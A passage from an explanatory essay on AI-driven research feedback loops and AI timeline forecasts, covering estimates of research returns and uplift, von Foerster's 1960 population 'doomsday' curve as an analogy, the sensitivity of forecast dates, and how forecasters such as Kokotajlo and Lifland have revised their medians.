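| Uplift is really 1.4 times | 2% | 15% | 0.14 |
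| Uplift was already 1.3 times in early 2025 | 7% | 15% | 0.46 |
| Staff are only a third of research inputs | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Better algorithms raise the ECI half as much | 9% | 31% | 0.28 |
| Research effort doubles each year instead of tripling | 9% | 10% | 0.89 |
| Research effort grows fivefold each year | 9% | 23% | 0.38 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold each year instead of tripling | 9% | 18% | 0.47 |
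| Efficiency grows tenfold each year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

Most plausible corrections to the uplift weaken the feedback. One of the largest is for the share of research that depends on people, because a researcher who gets four times as much done still needs chips for experiments. If salaries are a third of the cost of research, as in Epoch AI's estimate of training costs, and a company divides its budget efficiently, quadrupling the work of its staff raises total research effort only about 1.6 times.

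Ramez Naam, who is sceptical in his reading of OpenAI's data, argues that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain acceleration. Under Cunningham and colleagues' other values, his estimate would be right if the true uplift were between about 1.3 and 1.6 times. That range is close to the lower answers in METR's survey, so his conclusion is plausible even if Anthropic's staff are right about which tasks AI helps with and wrong only about how much it helps.

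Of the changes in the table, only tenfold yearly growth in efficiency, the highest published estimate, takes the feedback above 1. The assumption that research effort grows threefold a year is also shaky. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding has increased a hundredfold, which suggests that effort may now be growing much faster. That would lower *r* unless efficiency were growing faster too.

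The calculation also has a mismatch, because Anthropic's staff were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If the correct gap were 12 points, each point would have been worth about 12%.

A more serious problem is that 9% is an average over more than a year. If uplift doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, each of the first 12 would have been worth about 6% and each of the last four 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

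They also describe a way to estimate this value without asking people about their productivity. Older data on the trade-off between training and running models imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on a company's research effort depends on how much of its research budget it spends on running AI. If it spends 10%, a point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. Even if a point is worth 30% more copies, the company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. If a point is worth 15% more, the company couldn't reach it even by spending the whole budget.

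No AI company publishes this share, although it would be one of the most useful numbers. If it is still as small as Cunningham and colleagues suspect, the loop is probably well below the threshold. A rapid rise would suggest that the feedback was getting stronger, even if models were not yet improving any faster.

### Are models improving faster?

If AI were greatly speeding up research, new models should eventually improve faster too. Anthropic says METR's time horizons now double roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

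Its own examples show how much this depends on the period. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they don't show progress speeding up as coding agents spread. METR's tasks are also now too short to measure the best models precisely.

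The ECI has been steadier. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose at a similar pace, about 16 points a year. Scores rose much more slowly before April 2024, but the acceleration began before Claude Code existed and before anyone had good evidence that AI helped experienced programmers, so it probably had another cause.

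We can use Cunningham and colleagues' figures to check roughly how much of this AI could have caused. Tripling algorithmic efficiency each year should add about 7 points a year to the ECI. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which should add another 9 or 10. The total is 16 to 17 points a year, slightly more than the index has actually risen. If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the total would have been 23 to 25.

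The same check casts doubt on the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth, which put the feedback above 1. Growth that fast should add 15 points a year by itself, leaving almost none of the rise to be explained by larger training runs. But there is little public data on training compute since 2024, and if compute has grown much more slowly since then, better algorithms could account for more of the rise.

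Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress from AI. This is compatible with its staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift. If chips and other inputs did not also quadruple, research effort may have grown by a factor of only 1.6, which would not be enough to double the pace of progress.

A steady index can't rule out a smaller effect. If AI made algorithmic progress a fifth faster, it would add only about 1.4 points a year to the ECI, too little to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models. Research also takes time to affect the index, because a company has to train, test and release a model that uses the new methods. The best scores available in September 2026 therefore partly reflect research from earlier in the year, when Claude led far less of Anthropic's work than it did by August.

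## Why might a feedback loop make a fixed date forecast meaningless?

If AI keeps improving as steadily as it has since 2024, forecasting it is mostly a matter of extending a line. A forecaster picks a level that counts as human-level AI, sees when the line reaches it and announces a year. A feedback loop gives four reasons to distrust that year:

- The loop may change the rate of progress that the forecast assumes.
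- The date may depend so heavily on the strength of the feedback that nobody can measure it well enough.
- The event may lack a clear definition, because people improve with their tools and AI takes over their work task by task.
- The forecast may affect investment or regulation, and so change the date.

These are good objections to naming a single year, but some of them are much weaker against other kinds of forecast.

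### Extending a trend

Suppose human-level AI requires algorithms a thousand times as efficient as today's, and efficiency is tripling every year. If that rate holds, the gain takes 6.3 years. Now suppose AI does all the research from today on, with a fixed stock of chips. If the returns to research effort, *r*, are 1.5, progress speeds up and the same gain takes 2.5 years. If *r* is 0.7, progress slows and the gain takes about 39 years. The trend up to today is the same in all three cases.

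An old trend can still be a good guide when there is a feedback loop. Extending the trend in the number of transistors on a chip would have produced good forecasts for decades.

A fixed date forecast is most at risk of being meaningless when the feedback loop is about to change, for example because AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them. A forecaster can try to allow for this by using an equation that includes the feedback. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois derived a date from such an equation for the human population.

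### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying when they run out of room and food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. More people develop better technology, which lets the world support more people. Their equation makes the growth of the population, *N*, depend on its size, where *a* and *k* are constants:

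> growth of *N* per year = *a* × *N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

This has the same form as the equation for algorithmic efficiency, with 1 + 1/*k* as the growth exponent *p*. Because the exponent is above 1, the population becomes infinite at a date *t*₀:

> *N* = *K* ÷ (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted the curve *N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)<sup>*k*</sup> to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years, where *N* is the population in year *t*. The best fit had a *K* of 179 billion, a *k* of 0.99 and a *t*₀ of 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The growth exponent was therefore about 2. The population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until *t*₀, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

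The table compares the curve with population milestones from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | World population, in billions | The curve, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 |

The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the problem.

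### Why the population loop broke

The loop depended on better technology leading to more people. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population had grown mainly because fewer children died, rather than because families had more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Technology kept improving, but it increasingly made people richer instead of more numerous.

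The world population's growth rate peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Other sources put the peak as late as 1968, but the exact year hardly matters, since the yearly figures in FRED's *Population Growth for World* stay between 2.0% and 2.2% from 1963 to 1970. To stay on von Foerster's curve, the rate had to keep rising, to 2.1% by 1980, 3.7% by 2000 and 14% by 2020, but by 2020 it was below 1%.

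The forecast nevertheless looked accurate for another three decades. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) says that the population left the curve in 1961. The feedback did break down around then, but the number of people stayed ahead of the curve for much longer because it had grown faster than the curve required in the 1960s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that it fell behind around 1993, and that the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections.

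A forecast can keep coming true long after the mechanism behind it has failed. A check on a forecast of AI progress therefore needs to cover whether each link in the feedback loop still works and whether progress is speeding up as predicted. Comparing the latest model with the predicted curve may reveal the failure too late to be useful, perhaps decades too late.

### What the passed date shows

Von Foerster and his colleagues had good data by the standards of such forecasts. Their curve typically missed the population estimates by about 7%, and they gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years. But that margin came from the scatter of the estimates around the curve, so it couldn't include the chance that people would start having fewer children.

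Von Foerster's curve may have described only one period well. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) show that a single, more general equation can describe 12,000 years of population growth. It reduces to exponential growth, growth that levels off or von Foerster's curve when some of its terms are small enough to ignore. Data from such a period are presumably little help in predicting when those terms will start to matter.

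A feedback equation doesn't fully answer the objection to extending trends, because it allows the growth rate to change but assumes that the feedback stays the same. A forecast of AI progress that uses a constant *r* makes the same kind of assumption.

Population growth could still be forecast to some degree. Demographers, who studied births and deaths, understood the mechanism better than the people who fitted the curve. Our World in Data notes that demographers expected the slowdown, and some academics wrote to *Science* at the time to call the paper's prediction ridiculous.

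The passed date also doesn't show that AI can't accelerate. Slate Star Codex argues that economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960 because people no longer turned extra wealth into extra researchers. They built machines such as tractors instead, which can't do research. AI that does research could let wealth produce more researchers again, because a company can spend its revenue on running more AI researchers. This loop may well break too, but probably for a different reason, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

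### Small errors in *r*

The population's growth exponent was so far above 1 that small errors in it barely moved the forecast date. Estimates of the exponent for AI are closer to 1, where small errors move the date far more.

Suppose that AI does all the research with fixed compute, λ is 1 and algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year at the start. The equation then gives the time until efficiency becomes infinite:

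> years to infinity = 1 ÷ ((*p* − 1) × ln 3)

Here ln 3, the natural logarithm of 3, is the starting growth rate, and *p* − 1 equals 1 − 1/*r*. The table shows how long it would take to reach infinity and some smaller gains.

| *r* | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | From a thousandfold to a millionfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 years | 9.5 years | 20 years | Never |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | Never |
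| 1.05 | 2.0 years | 5.4 years | 3.9 years | 19 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years | 14 months | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| 1.9 | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 26 days | 1.9 years |

Lowering *r* from 1.9 to 1.5 delays the predicted date of infinity by less than a year, but lowering it from 1.2 to 1.05 delays the date by almost 14 years. At *r* = 1, there is no such date. Ho and Whitfill's ranges for AI include every value in the table, so their data are compatible both with reaching infinity in two years and with never reaching it.

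However, much of this sensitivity comes from asking about infinite progress, which real training runs would prevent anyway. A tenfold gain takes between 1.3 and 2.4 years for every value in the table. The feedback has had little time to change the pace by then, so an error in *r* has had little effect. The objection is therefore strong against dates for distant milestones but fairly weak against dates for near ones. A forecaster still needs to know the starting pace, since halving it would double every time in the table.

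Chance events can also shift the date, even if the equation is right. In 2020, David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, fitted a similar equation to world economic output since 10,000 BCE and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. He simulated twenty histories from the same starting point. Growth exploded before 3000 BCE in one history and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others.

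### As good as which human?

Even a forecaster who knew *r* exactly would have to define the event being forecast. "As good as a human researcher" could mean as good as a researcher with no AI, with last year's AI or with the best AI available.

Suppose a researcher without AI does one unit of research a year. AI alone does a quarter of a unit this year, and its output doubles every year. A researcher who uses AI always does one unit more than the AI would do alone. The AI then matches the unaided researcher in two years. It takes just over five years to reach 90% of the output of a researcher who uses AI, and it never fully matches that output, because the person still adds something. "Two years", "five years" and "never" are therefore all defensible answers to when AI will match a researcher, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

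In chess, a top engine eventually played better alone than with a human partner. This is a harder test than beating the human, and AI could pass the two tests many years apart.

Automating research task by task causes a similar problem. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. If the time horizon doubled every four months, AI would take over 90% of the remaining work in about 10 months and 99% in about 20, but never all of it. A forecast would therefore need to specify a level such as 99%, because full automation would have no date. The order in which tasks are automated also matters, because AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, as Chan and colleagues point out.

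A careful definition solves most of this problem by specifying who the humans are, which tools they may use, which tasks they do, how much the AI may cost and how often it must succeed. People who disagree about the date would then be forecasting the same event.

But someone also has to be able to check the result. A comparison with unaided people is hard to run once few people will work without AI. A definition that is easy to check, such as winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, may leave out what matters.

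### Can a forecast change its own date?

A forecast that human-level AI is near could attract investors, whose money would pay for more chips and bring the date forward. A warning could instead persuade a government to regulate or pause development, which would push the date back.

Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly AI progress might accelerate after full automation, and they ask policymakers to prepare ways to steer and constrain it. If governments slowed it, the estimate would not come true, but it could still have been right about what would have happened without their intervention.

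Von Foerster and his colleagues hoped to change the outcome too. They proposed keeping the population constant by reducing the average family to just over two children. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so their warning might seem to have worked.

Fear of overpopulation did a lot of harm, but it probably wasn't the main reason the forecast failed. Population growth peaked only about three years after the paper was published. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* came out later, in 1968. India's campaign of forced sterilisation began in 1975, and China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without these coercive policies.

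AI forecasts may be more likely than population forecasts to change the dates they predict. Population growth depends on how many children billions of families decide to have, whereas a few companies, investors and governments could change the pace of AI development in months.

A forecaster who knows how people will react can account for it in the forecast. Suppose that announcing "ten years" would attract enough investment to bring human-level AI in nine. Announcing "six years" would bring it in seven, because investment can speed up progress only so much. Announcing "eight years" would bring it in eight, so the forecaster should announce eight.

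Forecasters can't always correct for the way people will react to their forecasts. Suppose that human-level AI is four years away without a pause, and the government will impose a six-year pause if the forecast is under five years. A forecast under five years would then delay arrival to ten years, while a forecast of five years or more would lead to no pause and arrival in four. Any single date would be wrong, even though the government's reaction is completely predictable. A conditional forecast of "four years without a pause, ten with one" would be right whatever the government did.

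### Probabilities instead of a date

Defenders of forecasting can reply that a good forecaster should define an event and assign probabilities to a range of dates, and to the event never happening, instead of announcing a single year.

Uncertainty about the loop then becomes part of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks that *r* is equally likely to be 0.9, 1.05, 1.5 or 1.9, and accepts the other assumptions behind the table. They should give a 50% chance of a thousandfold gain within 2.5 years, a 75% chance of one within 5.4 years, and a 25% chance of never reaching infinity. They can't give a useful average date for reaching infinity, because no finite average can include "never", but the probabilities are still meaningful. Other people can also check the forecaster's probabilities over many forecasts, by seeing whether events the forecaster thought 70% likely happen about 70% of the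 time.

Acceleration can also bring people's forecasts closer together. Suppose one person thinks human-level AI needs a thousandfold gain in efficiency, and another thinks it needs a millionfold gain. At a constant rate, their dates are more than six years apart. If *r* is 1.5, they are only about three months apart, so the exact definition of human-level AI hardly affects the date. Similarly, in the earlier example of the researcher and the AI, if the AI's output quadrupled every year instead of doubling, the two answers would fall from two years and just over five to one year and 2.6.

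The two people's dates are close together only if the feedback is strong. They are almost four years apart if *r* is 1.05, and 20 years apart if it is 0.9. The two people may therefore end up arguing about *r* instead of what counts as human-level AI. A minimum generation time would also limit how close the dates could get, since three months is about the length of one frontier training run.

Probabilistic forecasts can also be far too overconfident to be useful. Starting from 2019, the model Roodman fitted for Open Philanthropy gave 2047 as the median year for infinite economic output, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. It gave a 1 in 10^69 probability that this would never happen. No one could reasonably be that sure of anything about the distant future, and Roodman called the result an impossible future.

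His calculation included random events and errors in the fit, but he assumed the equation would continue to apply. There were already signs that it might not. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier history, and since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than predicted. A forecaster needs to allow some probability that the equation is wrong, but can't estimate that probability from the fit.

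### Forecasts with conditions

A forecast can avoid some of these problems by stating what it depends on. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast one date for AI being able to do month-long tasks if compute keeps growing as before, and another four years later if growth slows as OpenAI projected. Readers who expect a different amount of compute can estimate roughly how much the date would change.

A forecast's conditions are most useful when someone can check them separately from the result. Good examples are the number of chips a company has, the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI, and whether a government has imposed a pause. If compute growth slows, the forecast that assumed constant growth no longer applies, and only the forecast that assumed slower growth needs to be right.

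Von Foerster's 1960 paper concluded that the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1962 follow-up in which von Foerster and his colleagues discussed "projections" versus "forecasts". In ordinary usage, a projection works out what follows from some assumptions, and a forecast also claims that the assumptions will hold. The 1960 paper was never wrong as a projection, but its condition was almost the same as its conclusion, so it gave readers little help in deciding whether to believe the date.

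A better forecast might have said that population growth would keep accelerating as long as families kept having about as many children while fewer of them died. Readers could then have watched birth rates and disregarded the date once families began having fewer children.

### Forecasts of the time between milestones

Forecasters can also predict the time between milestones. For example, Chan and colleagues estimated that, under their assumptions, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Two people who disagree by ten years about when full automation will happen can both accept this estimate.

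It can also be more useful than a date. A government that has no idea when AI research will become fully automated can still ask whether it could pass a law or set up an inspection system in the year and a half afterwards. If it couldn't, it would have to start before full automation, whatever the date.

Each interval also provides evidence about the next. In the example with fixed compute, if *r* is 1.5, the first tenfold gain takes about 18 months, the second 8 and the third less than 4. If *r* is 0.9, they take about 29, 37 and 48 months. Someone who had timed the first two could estimate *r* from them and predict the third. They would first need to check that the company hadn't also bought a lot more chips, because that would shorten the intervals too.

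This method is least reliable close to the threshold. If *r* is 1.05, the first two gains take about 24 and 21 months, and ordinary errors in measuring efficiency could easily hide the difference. Under strong feedback, the difference is obvious, but there may be little time to use it, because the third gain is complete less than four months after the second.

An interval forecast is also useful only to people who know that the first milestone has passed. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI produces and how quickly their algorithms are improving. Without such reports, the public might not learn that the year and a half had begun until most of it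 was over.

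## What dates have forecasters given, and how have they moved?

In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Since the late 1990s, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. He also expects a "singularity" in 2045, when people merge with vastly more powerful machines.

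Good's forecast was wrong, but Vinge's, which spans 25 years, may still be right. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI once seemed extreme but is now close to the dates that some professional forecasters give. He reached it mainly by extending trends in the price of computing, so the arrival of human-level AI in 2029 wouldn't show that feedback caused it.

### From a feedback loop to a calendar

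In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company that uses AI to build better AI. The company develops a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher and then superintelligence, within months of each other in 2027.

The scenario gives a multiplier for how many times faster algorithms improve at each stage than they would without AI's help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, about 4 when the superhuman coders arrive and about 50 by September 2027. It grows much more slowly than the AI workforce. The company's 200,000 coding agents only quadruple the pace, because coding is one part of research and the supply of chips still limits experiments.

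The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly Kokotajlo's median when he began writing the scenario, as his co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

The most likely single year can be well before the median, because AI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive before today. Many newspapers missed this distinction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecasters had moved their date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected that such coverage compared their old most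 likely year with a new median, and that several newspapers had presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

In December 2025, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new model of the feedback loop. The AI Futures Model tracks effective compute, as Davidson's 2023 model did, and repeats four steps:

1. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of coding and improves its "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments.
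2. Faster coding and better choices speed up research, within the limits of the chips available for experiments.
3. Research makes algorithms more efficient.
4. Better algorithms and additional chips increase effective compute.

The forecasters focus on two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "top-expert" AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what they mean by AGI (artificial general intelligence).

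Both definitions are hard to apply. In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader objected that no company faces the choice in the definition of an automated coder, and another that "virtually" could mean almost anything. One of the forecasters accepted the weaknesses of the coder milestone but said all the alternatives they had considered seemed worse.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

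The table shows both men's median forecasts for top-expert AI. The early figures are approximate because the men were sometimes answering slightly different questions. The April 2026 figures come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that the forecasters reported.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
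| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded Kokotajlo that a large gap would remain between scoring well on benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland corrected mistakes in their earlier model and took into account evidence that AI could slow programmers down. He moved his date to 2035 after seeing early results from the new model.

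Other forecasters were making similar revisions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI R&D by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

Forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newer models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced what he thought an automated coder would need to achieve, from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year.

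Lifland's requirement was 125 years. On the AI Futures Project's blog, he changed Kokotajlo's assumptions to his own to show how much each disagreement mattered.

| Assumptions | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Time horizons double every 4.5 months instead of every 4 | October 2028 |
| The required time horizon is also 125 years instead of one | December 2029 |

In the model, the time horizon grows 125-fold in 14 months because progress speeds up. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same growth would take about 31 months.

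### Replacing time horizons with uplift

It isn't clear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other methods in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates the uplift AI gives programmers.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the extra productivity from AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that uplift is now 2 times, that the extra productivity doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20 times. The extra productivity would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from mid-August 2026.

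The table changes one of these guesses at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the extra part | Uplift from an automated coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 20 times | May 2028 |
| 4 times, as Anthropic's staff report | 5 months | 20 times | September 2027 |
| 1.04 times, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 5 months | 20 times | April 2030 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 20 times | November 2027 |
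| 2 times | 5 months | 32 times | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about how much AI helps today is enough to move the date by two and a half years. The doubling time is also uncertain. It depends partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. But the earlier figure comes from about 30 heavy users of Claude Code, so the two groups surveyed may not be comparable.

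The automated coder arrives somewhat earlier in the full model than in the simple calculation, because the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work. With Kokotajlo's assumptions, the uplift method gives a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. The same comment gives November 2028 as Kokotajlo's overall median for top-expert AI.

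All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. That seems reasonable, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

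The forecasters also compare real events with the 2027 scenario. In April 2026, they estimated that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they estimated 70–90%. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because in between they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute. They also acknowledge that some predictions were clearly wrong, such as one that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026.

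In August, the model also began to include the time it takes to train a new system with better algorithms, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely. The forecasts also began to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government could delay these milestones without proving the forecasts wrong. The AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update by 24 November 2026.

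### Other dates, for other events

Other well-known dates are for different events, and some aren't really forecasts. Sam Altman called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" of OpenAI, which doesn't imply that the company thinks it will probably succeed, and he conceded that it might fail.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. In September 2026, Anthropic's index still showed no area of its research that AI carried out without human involvement, so the forecast will probably prove too early.

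The table also includes estimates from Jack Clark of Anthropic, the forecasting platform Metaculus, a 2025 pilot study by METR, and a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The last two contain forecasts from both experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's experts | AI progress becomes three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
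| METR's superforecasters | The same | 8% by 2029 |
| Jack Clark | An AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes several tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI, which also has to assemble a model car and pass a two-hour Turing test | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
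| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

Clark's 60% is a forecast of automation and the 20% from METR's experts is a forecast of acceleration, so the two need not conflict. An AI could build its successor without human help while a shortage of chips still slowed progress. Clark also gave his estimate in 2026, when there was more evidence of what AI could do.

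The 2050 date is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would reach this level before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of reaching the level by then is only about 40%, and the unconditional median is after 2050.

According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters thought general AI was about fifty years away in the early 2020s and only about five years away in early 2025. In July 2026 their date was October 2032. By that September it had moved slightly later, to February 2033, according to a reader writing on the AI Futures Project's blog. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved slightly earlier over the same summer.

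### What AI researchers expect

Interviews can show why people disagree, which surveys and prediction platforms rarely do. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers and asked for the reasons behind their views. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

They agreed more about how AI research would be automated than about when. Seventeen of the 25 expected AI to get better at coding first and then gradually take over research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route from coding to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

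The sceptics' most common reason was a shortage of compute, which came up in 11 interviews. Data came up in five. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so it is hard to train AI to produce one.

Company researchers relied more on what they had seen. One recalled that earlier arguments against rapid progress had "just turned out to be false". Another was willing to assume that time horizons would keep doubling every four months, and thought AI might need five more doublings to reach 40-hour tasks, which would take until about spring 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, ahead of this schedule.

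Each side also has reasons to be biased. Academics told the interviewers that colleagues might dismiss them as cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and those companies benefit from impressing investors. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some participants through personal recommendations, so the proportions may not hold for AI researchers in general.

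### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Forecast dates often differ by a few years depending on which event is being forecast. Metaculus forecasters expect general AI about four years after weakly general AI. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median dates for an automated coder and a top-expert AI were about a year apart, and Lifland's about three years.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an automated coder were two years apart, mostly because Lifland requires more of a system before he counts it as one. Their medians for top-expert AI were four years apart, so about half of that gap comes from what they expect after coding is automated. They disagree most about how quickly AI's research taste will improve. When Lifland put his lower estimate of that rate into Kokotajlo's version of the model, the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

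Definitions explain much less of the roughly twenty-year gap between Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. His top-expert AI has to match the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is roughly as demanding as the experts' threshold of outperforming 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so they must disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The strength of the feedback is probably an important part of this disagreement, but its exact share of the gap is unknown because the experts' dates don't show how much feedback they assume.

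More evidence hasn't brought all forecasters' dates closer together. A reader of the August update by Lifland and colleagues pointed out that the gap between the two men's medians had not narrowed as the dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". People who agree about test scores can also disagree about dates. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, some people expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

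### How precise can these forecasts be?

Even short-range forecasts have missed in both directions. According to Epoch AI, forecasters as a group overestimated AI progress in 2025. In mid-January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast how far time horizons would rise by the end of the year, and by early March the forecast already looked too low.

Kokotajlo's median date moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026, then a year and a half earlier in the next three months. But in April 2026 it was almost the same as in 2021, so in his forecasts, at least, AI has not stayed a fixed number of years away, though the date may still be wrong.

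Forecasters sometimes give a month, but a revision of a few months is small compared with these swings. Kokotajlo's version of the uplift method has a median of October 2027, but its range of November 2026 to May 2031 is a better guide to what it implies. That range still leaves a 20% chance that the automated coder arrives earlier or later, and it doesn't fully allow for the possibility that the model is wrong.

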